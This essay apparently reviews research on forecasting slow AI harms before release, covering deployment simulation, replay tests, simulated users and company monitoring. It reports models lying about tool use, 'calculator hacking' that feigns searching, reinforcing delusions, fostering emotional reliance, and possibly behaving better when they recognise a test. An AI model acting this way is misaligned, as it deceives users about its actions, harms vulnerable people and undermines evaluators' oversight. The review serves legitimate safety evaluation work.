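Engineers can't wait ten years to find out whether a chip will last that long, so they test it at high temperatures. Heat speeds up many of the processes that wear out a chip, and a few weeks in an oven can do as much damage as several years of normal use. AI developers have begun to try similar shortcuts, such as replaying old conversations to a new model or having one model play a user while another responds. Like the oven test, these shortcuts work only if they cause the same failures as normal use.

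### How six weeks in an oven can replace nine years

Engineers call this accelerated life testing. They usually calculate the speed-up with a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

acceleration factor = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing replaces. T₁ is the temperature in normal use and T₂ is the temperature in the test, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process responds to heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin.

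If a chip normally runs at 55°C and engineers test it at 125°C, the expression in brackets is about 4.35 for a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and e^4.35 is about 78. A thousand hours (six weeks) in the oven therefore replaces 78,000 hours of normal use, or nearly nine years.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.5 eV the factor would be only 22, and the same six weeks would replace about two and a half years. So engineers measure the activation energy by heating batches of chips to several temperatures and recording how much sooner the hotter ones fail.

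The formula also assumes that heat causes the failure that matters. At 250°C it gives a factor of about 10,000, but ordinary solder melts below that temperature, and chips in normal use don't fail from melted solder. Testing in a dry oven can't show corrosion from damp air.

Engineers can also speed up the use of a product without adding stress. A family that opens a kitchen cupboard 20 times a day will open it 73,000 times in ten years, and a machine that opens it every five seconds will get there in just over four days. That test shows whether the hinge will wear out but not whether it will rust, because rust depends on years of exposure to kitchen air. Some AI harms, like wear, depend on the number of messages or steps, while others, like rust, depend on how much time passes.

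### Replaying real conversations to a new model

OpenAI has tried a shortcut of this kind, which it calls deployment simulation. It announced the method in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the details come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

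1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model reads the conversation up to that point and writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts how many of the replies show each known kind of misbehaviour. That rate is the forecast.
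5. If the company releases the model, the same graders count the same misbehaviour in real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the model's behaviour in real use, although they had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

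| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before, got it right in 7 (54%). Across all the kinds of misbehaviour, including dishonesty, simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes that large. The typical forecast was off by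 a factor of 1.5.

Simulation did less well against the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was no lower. Its advantage was on the kinds whose rates changed a lot. There were also 11 of these, and simulation was closer on 8 of them.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and estimate that with a perfect match the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was that the test software generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they have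 since corrected. Even so, their audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

Encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional beliefs are the two kinds of misbehaviour closest to the slow harms in users. For both, the forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the real rate rose, more than doubling for emotional reliance. The mismatch in the test set-up may explain this too, but these are the forecasts that someone worried about slow harms would most want to rely on.

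Replayed conversations have the advantage of being harder for a model to recognise as tests than written tests are. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the test could miss failures. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the material from each standard test.

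OpenAI also tried the method on agents, using about 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had worked with a coding agent. A session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second model make up the tools' responses. They showed a third model two endings of a session, one real and one simulated, and had it guess which was real. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, which is about chance.

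### What one regenerated reply leaves out

Deployment simulation regenerates a single reply. Williams and colleagues call this a single-turn approximation and acknowledge that it may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other. The user's messages in the replay are real, but she wrote them in response to the old model.

Replaying the old model's conversations can mislead if the new model changes its users. Suppose one message in every 1,000 comes from someone with a grand private theory, and both models endorse such theories half the time. Replay predicts 50 endorsements per 100,000 replies, which is correct on launch day. But suppose the new model is better at drawing people into such theories, so that by the sixth month twice as many users have one. The real rate would then be 100 per 100,000, and replay could not have shown the increase.

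In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement. This suggests that adaptation didn't matter much for the misbehaviour they tracked over the period they checked. But their graders looked for faults visible in a single reply, such as lying about a tool. The check on GPT-5.4 also covered only days 7 to 21 after its release, so an effect that took two months to build up could not have made the forecasts look worse or the extra turns look useful.

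Real use also changes while a model is in service. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so they can't attribute the variation to users. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which helps forecast the rate next month but not next year.

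OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also scores each reply separately, as do the forecasts of rare failures from the riskiest queries, so it can't measure the combined effect of many replies on a user.

### Replaying the conversations that went wrong

A test can also replay only conversations known to have gone badly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) does this with the chat logs of people who had been through delusional spirals. It uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each, from 18 users. At each user message, the model under test reads the real conversation so far and writes a reply, which a judge model scores for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The next test item returns to the real transcript, so the test doesn't measure how the model's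 own replies would change the rest of the conversation.

In the original conversations, 86% of the chatbot's replies in the relevant stretches showed the kind of delusional behaviour each stretch was testing for. Newer models ranged from 11% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70% for Grok 4.20. These differences are useful for comparing models, but the drop from 86% overstates the improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and it scored only 50% when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations. They expected a drop because they had chosen stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a model that behaves badly only some of the time will look better on a second run even if it hasn't changed.

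The researchers also ran the test with up to 400 earlier messages added from each conversation. This part most resembles an accelerated test, because a model reads in seconds a conversation that took a person days to write. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After allowing for how the chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6, with no clear effect on sycophancy.

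This failure appears to be the same one that occurs in ordinary use, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But the self-harm figures come from at most six users, and 350 messages is a small number for a heavy user. Allan Brooks averaged more than that per day with ChatGPT during his spiral.

Replay could make a model look better or worse than it would be in real use. The test leaves out the memory features that carry material between chats, and these could make real use worse. But a newer model might never have let the conversation reach the point being tested. If it would have told the user at message 10 that his theory was wrong, its reply to message 300 of his conversation with a different model is weak evidence of how it would treat him.

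### Programs that play vulnerable users

To see how a whole conversation develops, researchers need someone to answer the chatbot, but trying to make a volunteer delusional would be unethical. They therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side. Most of these conversations are short.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest kind of simulated user, whose messages a clinician wrote in advance. Each of the 16 scenarios has 12 turns. The user chats casually for three turns, voices early delusional ideas for three, becomes convinced for three, and then asks for help with something harmful. Of 128 conversations with eight widely used models, 51 contained no suggestion that the user seek help. Models did worse when the user hinted at a harmful plan than when the user stated it.

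*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations with 30 invented people, played by a language model and based on 40 real case reports. Each conversation lasts 16 turns, and the user becomes more distressed until, in the last four turns, they talk about harming themselves or someone else. To isolate the effect of delusions, the researchers ran two versions of each person, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. Without the delusion, the rate was below 6% for every model.

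In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user tries to make the chatbot fail. The researchers combined five conditions, such as mania and insecure attachment, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance, and ran 810 conversations of at most 10 turns. Concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Part of that rise may have come from the simulated user planning how to provoke a failure. Clinicians rated the realism of the exchanges 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial.

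In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) ran longer conversations of 34 turns. Each simulated user imitated a real Reddit user, based on five of that person's posts. Some of these Reddit users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and the others had posted about topics such as cooking and engineering. In conversations with three chatbots, the simulated users based on the first group used language increasingly similar to posts from those forums, while for those based on the second group the similarity stayed level or fell.

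| Study | Who writes the user's messages | Turns | What makes the user get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A clinician, in advance | 12 | The script |
| Aquilina and colleagues | A model playing an invented person | 16 | Instructions that change on a fixed schedule |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | A model trying to provoke a failure | 10 at most | The model's plan |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | A model imitating a Reddit user | 34 | The conversation itself |

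In the first two tests, the user gets worse on a fixed schedule, whatever the chatbot does. Even if a chatbot talked the user out of the delusion at turn 6, it would still find them suicidal at turn 13. These tests therefore measure how a chatbot treats a person in crisis, which is valuable, but they can't show whether it caused the crisis or how long the crisis would take to develop. Aquilina and colleagues similarly say that their schedules do not model the full course of real distress.

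Only the Reddit study lets the simulated user change in response to the chatbot. Its result depends on whether the simulated user changes as a real one would, but the researchers checked only that it wrote in the right style. A simulated user's language was more similar to the imitated person's (0.75 to 0.80 on a correlation scale) than to a random person's (0.61 to 0.70). But it could match the imitated person's style without changing as that person would. The researchers describe their results as findings about language and make no clinical claims.

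### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people. The people played the customers in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and dealt with the same AI agent as the simulators. The tasks came from a test that normally uses a simulated customer.

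The researchers combined six comparisons into a score from 0 to 100. Four covered customers' behaviour: how they phrased things, how much they revealed at once, when they asked for clarification and how they reacted to mistakes. The other two covered how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and four models trained specifically for simulation or humanlike behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

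The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and adjusted without complaint when the agent made a mistake. If an agent books the wrong day, a person may say that she has already asked for Thursday twice, while a simulated customer just asks whether the booking can be moved. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people. Simulators also rated the agents more generously than people did, and GPT-5.1 overrated overall performance by 18% of the scale.

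The real gap may be wider, because the people in this study were paid to act as customers. Someone who has lost $400 on a cancelled flight is probably angrier than someone reading about it on an instruction card.

Such differences could distort a test for delusions in either direction. A simulated user who agrees too easily might adopt a false belief faster than a real user would, but might also accept a correction immediately when a real user would argue for hours. Simulated users also write in more uniform styles than people do, which is a serious limitation if harm falls mainly on unusual people. In tests with a fixed number of turns, the simulated user can't leave, whereas a real user may get bored, go to bed or be called to dinner, any of which might interrupt a delusional spiral.

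Giving simulators more detailed instructions helps to some extent. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which simulators given a profile of the user agreed better with human evaluations. A profile can describe what a person is like at the start, but to predict the sixth month of use, a simulator would also need information about how that person changes.

### Which slow harms can a test speed up?

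Errors in agents are the easiest to bring out with accelerated tests, because most of them depend on how much the agent is used. The exceptions are failures that occur only when something outside the agent changes. OpenAI's simulated tools could make accelerated tests more realistic, although OpenAI checked the tools' realism only on the final part of each session.

A chatbot's behaviour late in a long conversation is fairly easy to test, because a developer can supply the earlier messages. A standard run of DelusionEval, one such test, cost between $34 and $228 per model. At that price, developers could run a similar test before every release, adding thousands of earlier messages and stored memories to match heavy use.

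Changes in a user's beliefs are harder to simulate. Chandra and colleagues' ideal reasoner updates its beliefs by a fixed rule and can complete 100 rounds of conversation in an instant, but a real person's beliefs also depend on sleep, friends and what they read between messages. A simulation that runs six months of messages in one afternoon leaves out the time in which a brother might have talked the user out of a false belief. Simulations are therefore better for comparing how much two chatbots strengthen a false belief than for predicting how many people will fall ill or when.

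Attachment is also hard to study with accelerated tests because a bigger dose doesn't always have a bigger effect. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. A company that tested its warmest version to get faster results could have concluded that warmth was fairly harmless. Similarly, engineers can use a hot oven to predict how long a device will last on a cooler desk only if more heat reliably brings the same failure sooner.

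Having real volunteers use a chatbot more intensively can also cause problems that ordinary use would not. Volunteers who chatted for eight hours a day would accumulate 112 hours in two weeks. At 5.3 minutes a day, the average in Fang and colleagues' trial, that would take about three and a half years. But the volunteers would also lose two weeks of work, exercise and time with friends, so if they became lonely, the cause might be the schedule and not the chatbot.

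No current simulation can speed up skill loss or child development. A language model playing a doctor who has relied on AI for three years has not lost any skills, and it can only write what such a doctor might say, based on what people have already written about deskilling. Simulating population-wide harms has a related problem. A researcher could simulate 10,000 programmers and watch them abandon a public forum, but how fast they left would depend on her instructions.

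### Checking a simulator against long-term human data

Engineers can check an acceleration factor by comparing chips that failed in the oven with chips that failed in normal use. None of the studies of simulated users described here compares simulated users with real ones over months. To do that, researchers would need to follow real people for the whole period, simulate them based on their first weeks of use, and test whether the simulated people have the same outcomes as the real ones.

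Kirk and colleagues' trial would be a good first test of simulated users because it is short and has clear results. Simulated users could have the same 20 conversations with the same warm and cold chatbots and answer the same questions. A good simulator would reproduce both the warm chatbots' shrinking lead and the rising distress at the prospect of losing them. Simulators tend to rate generously, so they might well keep giving the warm version high ratings to the last day. Researchers would have to make sure that the model simulating the users had not been exposed to the published trial, or it might reproduce the results from memory.

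A simulator should also beat the simple guess that nobody will change. If most people's loneliness barely changes over a year, that guess will look accurate while missing everyone who was harmed. OpenAI's forecasts also had trouble beating an assumption of no change. Researchers should score the simulator on the people who got much better or much worse, and keep some of the human data hidden until the predictions are fixed.

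The most useful test of a simulator is whether it correctly predicts which of two products will do more harm. A company could randomly assign new users to two versions of a chatbot, use simulations to predict which group would be worse off after six months, and then check the prediction against what happened. One correct prediction would be weak evidence because a random guess would be right half the time, but five out of five would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Running all five comparisons at once would take six months instead of two and a half years.

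The company would need dated conversations from each volunteer and repeated measurements of things like sleep, friendships and beliefs, including for people who stopped using the product. The chat logs from people who went through delusional spirals lack those measurements because nobody was surveying the users at the time.

Like an early marker, a simulator can save time only after at least one such full-length check, and only for similar products and people. Just as engineers measure the activation energy again when they change the material in a chip, a company would need to check its simulator again after adding a feature such as persistent memory, which could change how quickly attachment or a false belief develops. The longest human studies of companion chatbots so far last about a year, so a simulator checked against them could support claims about the first year of use, but its predictions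 for year three would be untested.

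## What can developers see of long-term effects on their users?

The companies that run chatbots hold the longest records of how people use them. A provider can look up a user's first messages and her most recent ones, which no outside researcher can do without the user's help. But those records contain only what she chose to tell the chatbot. The main company studies have mostly counted worrying messages or conversations over a short period, and none shows whether users were better or worse off a year later.

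### What an account contains and what it leaves out

A provider usually has a user's messages, the chatbot's replies, the time of each, the account used, and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. From these it can work out how long the user talks, at what hours, and whether their favourite subjects are changing.

A developer doesn't know what a user was like before she signed up. If she mentions in her first week that she sleeps badly, the developer can't tell whether the problem is new or years old. It knows about her job, friends and medication only if she brings them up. OpenAI's 2025 study of emotional use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, reports that the company does not collect basic facts that researchers would want to adjust for, such as gender or earlier experience with AI.

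A provider also can't see what its users do with rival products. Allan Brooks built up his delusion in ChatGPT, but a reply from Gemini helped end it, so neither OpenAI nor Google had a full record of what happened. Switching between chatbots can also make things worse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes people who believed they had a cosmic mission and often cited other chatbots' answers as further evidence for it.

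Some conversations are missing because users delete them, and users may be most likely to delete the ones they are ashamed of. Researchers also exclude some conversations. OpenAI's study analysed only those in English, while Sharma and colleagues looked only at consumer accounts and dropped conversations in which the user had malicious aims.

And when an account goes quiet, the provider can't tell why. The user may have recovered, moved to another app or gone into hospital.

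### OpenAI's studies of attachment and distress

For the 2025 study, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 automated classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot calls the user "honey". They ran about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the classifiers' answers.

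The researchers compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken-conversation feature. One was a random sample. The other was "power users", people who ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day of the study, which began in late 2024. About 6,000 power users remained after the researchers excluded people who mostly spoke languages other than English.

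Even in this group, emotional conversations were concentrated in a few people. Most power users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. A company that looked only at its average user would miss these people.

Because the researchers could link conversations to accounts, they could also follow each person over time. For everyone with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that set off each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or falling, which is mildly reassuring, but people entered the group on one of their heaviest days, so some decline afterwards was likely whatever the chatbot did. The researchers could not say why the other lines rose, because they had too little information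 to separate the model's influence from events in people's lives.

They also showed both groups a pop-up survey and received 4,076 replies. People who called ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often, which suggests that the labels measure something real. But only about 400 people both answered the survey and talked mostly in English. The survey also ran only once, so it can't show whether anyone's feelings changed.

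In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for its whole service. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these rates:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

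ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Some users appear in more than one row.

OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. For example, if 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The company would then report a rate more than twice the true one.

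The weekly figures also don't show how long the signs last. The 560,000 people who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week could be the same people all year, many of them seriously ill. They could also be different people each week, which would bring the yearly total to 29 million, most of whom had one bad week or one odd conversation. OpenAI could find out by checking how many of this week's flagged users it had also flagged a month earlier, but it did not publish that number.

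OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations counted 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, though any two clinicians agreed on how to rate a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. These are worthwhile improvements in the chatbot's replies, but a user who regularly receives careful replies can still get worse.

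In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, a change that may matter more for slow harms. Its launch checks in April 2025 did not cover emotional reliance.

### Anthropic's count of disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or with its data, studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often Claude might disempower its users. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

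According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, one in 2,100 their value judgements, and one in 6,000 their actions. An example of the first is a chatbot confirming that the government is plotting against the user. An example of the third is a chatbot writing every message in a courtship while the user pastes them in.

One in 1,300 is the rate of conversations with the potential to seriously mislead someone. It doesn't measure how many people came to believe or do anything as a result. To find out, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs in the text, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). These are probably underestimates,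 since few people go back to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out. Anthropic describes the signs as reasonable evidence, not confirmation.

The grading was also fairly rough. Claude's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation the human didn't grade "severe." The first filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have let through.

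People often liked these conversations. This finding doesn't describe the one in 1,300, because it comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 exchanges from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings are therefore least useful for detecting delusions, because a user convinced that he has uncovered a conspiracy is likely to rate the AI's help highly.

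The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why. One possible explanation is that as models make fewer simple mistakes, people complain about mistakes less, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of those that are rated.

### When every conversation looks harmless

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Privacy rules limited the researchers to one transcript at a time, so they couldn't tell whether that would mean 76,000 people having one such conversation each or 7,600 people having ten each.

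Developers who read one transcript at a time can also miss a harm completely. For example, an invented user, Tom, has a few ordinary conversations a week with a chatbot.

| Month | What Tom asks | How a grader would see that conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| January | Help with a polite message to get out of a dinner, because he is tired | Harmless |
| March | How to tell his football team that he is taking a break | Harmless |
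| May | Whether he has to go to his cousin's wedding. The chatbot lists reasons on both sides | Harmless, even good |
| July | A good film to watch tonight, and then an hour's chat about it | Harmless |
| September | Recipes for one person that freeze well | Harmless |

Read in order, Tom's conversations show him dropping out of his social life while a chatbot makes each step a little easier. No single reply deserves a bad grade, and a developer who regenerated each one with a newer model would find nothing to fix. To notice the pattern, the company would have to link his conversations, compare September with January, and look for a change that classifiers of single messages don't measure.

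Even then the developer couldn't be sure. Tom may have a new baby, or he may have left a football team he hated and started seeing more of his neighbours. Asking him would be the quickest way to find out.

A user at risk can seem fine most of the time. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those users wrote about as much as everyone else, roughly six in seven of their messages showed no such signs.

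### Incentives, privacy and short memories

Companies have commercial reasons not to look closely for long-term harm. Some of the conversations that may do harm are ones that customers enjoy and come back for. A company that follows its users for a year and finds damage will have to pay to fix it, and may have produced evidence for lawsuits against it. Companies also decide what to measure and whether to publish the results. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to publish figures that drew attention to problems with their own products.

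Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would like best. In Anthropic's study, Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 conversations they wrote to lead a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement. They drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to choose the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. So this model did not strongly encourage the disempowering behaviour that users reward with a thumbs-up, but it did little to discourage it either.

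Privacy is a better reason for caution. To spot Tom's withdrawal, a company would need to keep an ongoing record of every user's private life. That record could leak, become evidence in a divorce case or be used to sell the user things. A compromise is possible, as OpenAI's study linked labels to accounts for months without anyone reading the conversations. But dated labels such as "lonely" and "dependent" are sensitive when linked to an account, even without the conversations.

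Limits on how long companies keep data protect users, but they also erase evidence of how a slow harm began. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so its study of trends had to rely on rated ones. If a company deleted conversations after six months, it could not compare a user's first month with the twelfth unless it had saved measurements from the first. Saving a few dated measurements for users who agree to it would solve most of this problem without keeping the conversations.

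Current safeguards also take little account of earlier conversations. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

### Following volunteers for a year

A company could avoid many of these problems by asking a group of users for permission to follow them. New users, asked on the day they sign up, would be the most useful, because researchers could record their starting point, including their use of other chatbots, before the product had any effect. After that, a five-minute questionnaire each month would be enough, and each volunteer could name a friend or relative for the researchers to contact if the volunteer stops replying.

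In the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, each person who completed 28 days received $100. At that rate, paying people for a year would cost $1,300 each, or $13 million for 10,000 people. The trial recruited 2,539 people and ended with 981, or 39%. If the same share stayed for a year, the company would have to recruit about 26,000 people to end with 10,000. It would probably need more, since people would have more time to drop out.

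Ten thousand ordinary users would still be too few to study the worst outcomes. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, only about 15 of them would show heightened attachment in any given week. The study would therefore need to oversample heavy users, then give each of them less weight when calculating overall rates.

Some difficulties would remain. The people most attached to a chatbot may refuse to let anyone watch, and those who agree may behave better because they know someone is watching. Researchers would need a comparison group, and they would need to decide in advance what to do if a volunteer's messages suggest that he is about to hurt himself. Outsiders would be more likely to trust the results if a university held the data and could publish without the company's approval.

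### What people outside the company can find out

Outside researchers generally can't see the logs, but they have four other kinds of evidence.

| Source | Follows one person over time? | Covers life outside the chat? | Shows how common a harm is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | Yes | Only what the user typed or tells an interviewer | No |
| One-off surveys | No | Yes, as people report it | Roughly, if the sample is good |
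| Social media posts | Rarely | Whatever the writer mentions | No |
| Clinical records | Yes | In part | Only among patients, and only if staff asked about chatbots |

Donated logs range from the histories of the 19 people whose delusional spirals Moore and colleagues studied to much larger public collections. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tested whether outsiders could check the company's models with one of these collections, WildChat. It holds a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing what they wrote. The researchers ran deployment simulation for five newer models on about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the forecasts came within a factor of three or four of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for old conversations. But in about two-thirds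 of the conversations the user sent no more than two messages, so WildChat is of little use for studying failures that build up over time.

Unlike company logs, surveys can include people who never use AI. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues analysed survey answers from 20,847 adults in all 50 states. About 10% used generative AI every day, and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher. If 20 in every 100 other people were depressed, 30% higher odds would mean that about 25 in every 100 daily users were depressed.

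The survey took place in April and May 2025, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Each person answered only once, so the results can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first. The participants came from online panels that people choose to join, so they may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

What people use AI for also matters. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether users wanted emotional advice, facts or better prose. The link between AI use and depression was strongest among people who used AI mainly for personal purposes. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI after adjusting for other differences. Students who used AI to look things up had slightly fewer depressive symptoms, and those who used it for company had slightly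 more.

A smaller survey, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, asked 952 people how much distress they felt from experiences that can precede psychosis. The 106 who had never used generative AI scored about the same as those who had. But people who used it several times a day had an average distress score of 21.8, compared with 12.7 for less frequent users. Again, nobody knows whether the heavy use or the distress came first. Surveying the same people again six months later would help answer that and cost far less than a trial.

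Social media posts arrive sooner than survey results. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 about harm from AI, which they sorted into 12 broad categories. One growing concern was the grief people feel when a company discontinues an AI companion. A classifier of chat messages might miss this grief because it starts after the chats have ended.

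The counts are less reliable than the categories. When the researchers checked a sample of 50 posts the model had picked out, only 70% were about harm. They also chose to search the forums with the highest share of such posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. Forums that had recently become worried about AI were therefore more likely to be included, which could make concern seem to grow faster than it did. Rowe and colleagues say that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and they present the posts as early warnings to investigate by other means.

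Unlike the other sources, clinical records contain a professional's dated judgement that somebody was ill. But clinicians may not have asked about chatbots, which could explain why the notes for some of the Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI don't mention chatbot use.

### What the law requires after release

Regulators are starting to require some monitoring. Rowe and colleagues cite Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A general chatbot that people use for company or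 advice will often fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death or serious harm to health. A suicide after months of conversation could qualify if the company learns of it and has reason to think its model contributed, but an empty social calendar like Tom's would not.

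California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also submit an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in despair or because the software has become better at detecting them, and it won't show what happened to those users afterwards.

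## How much of the delay can faster laboratory work remove?

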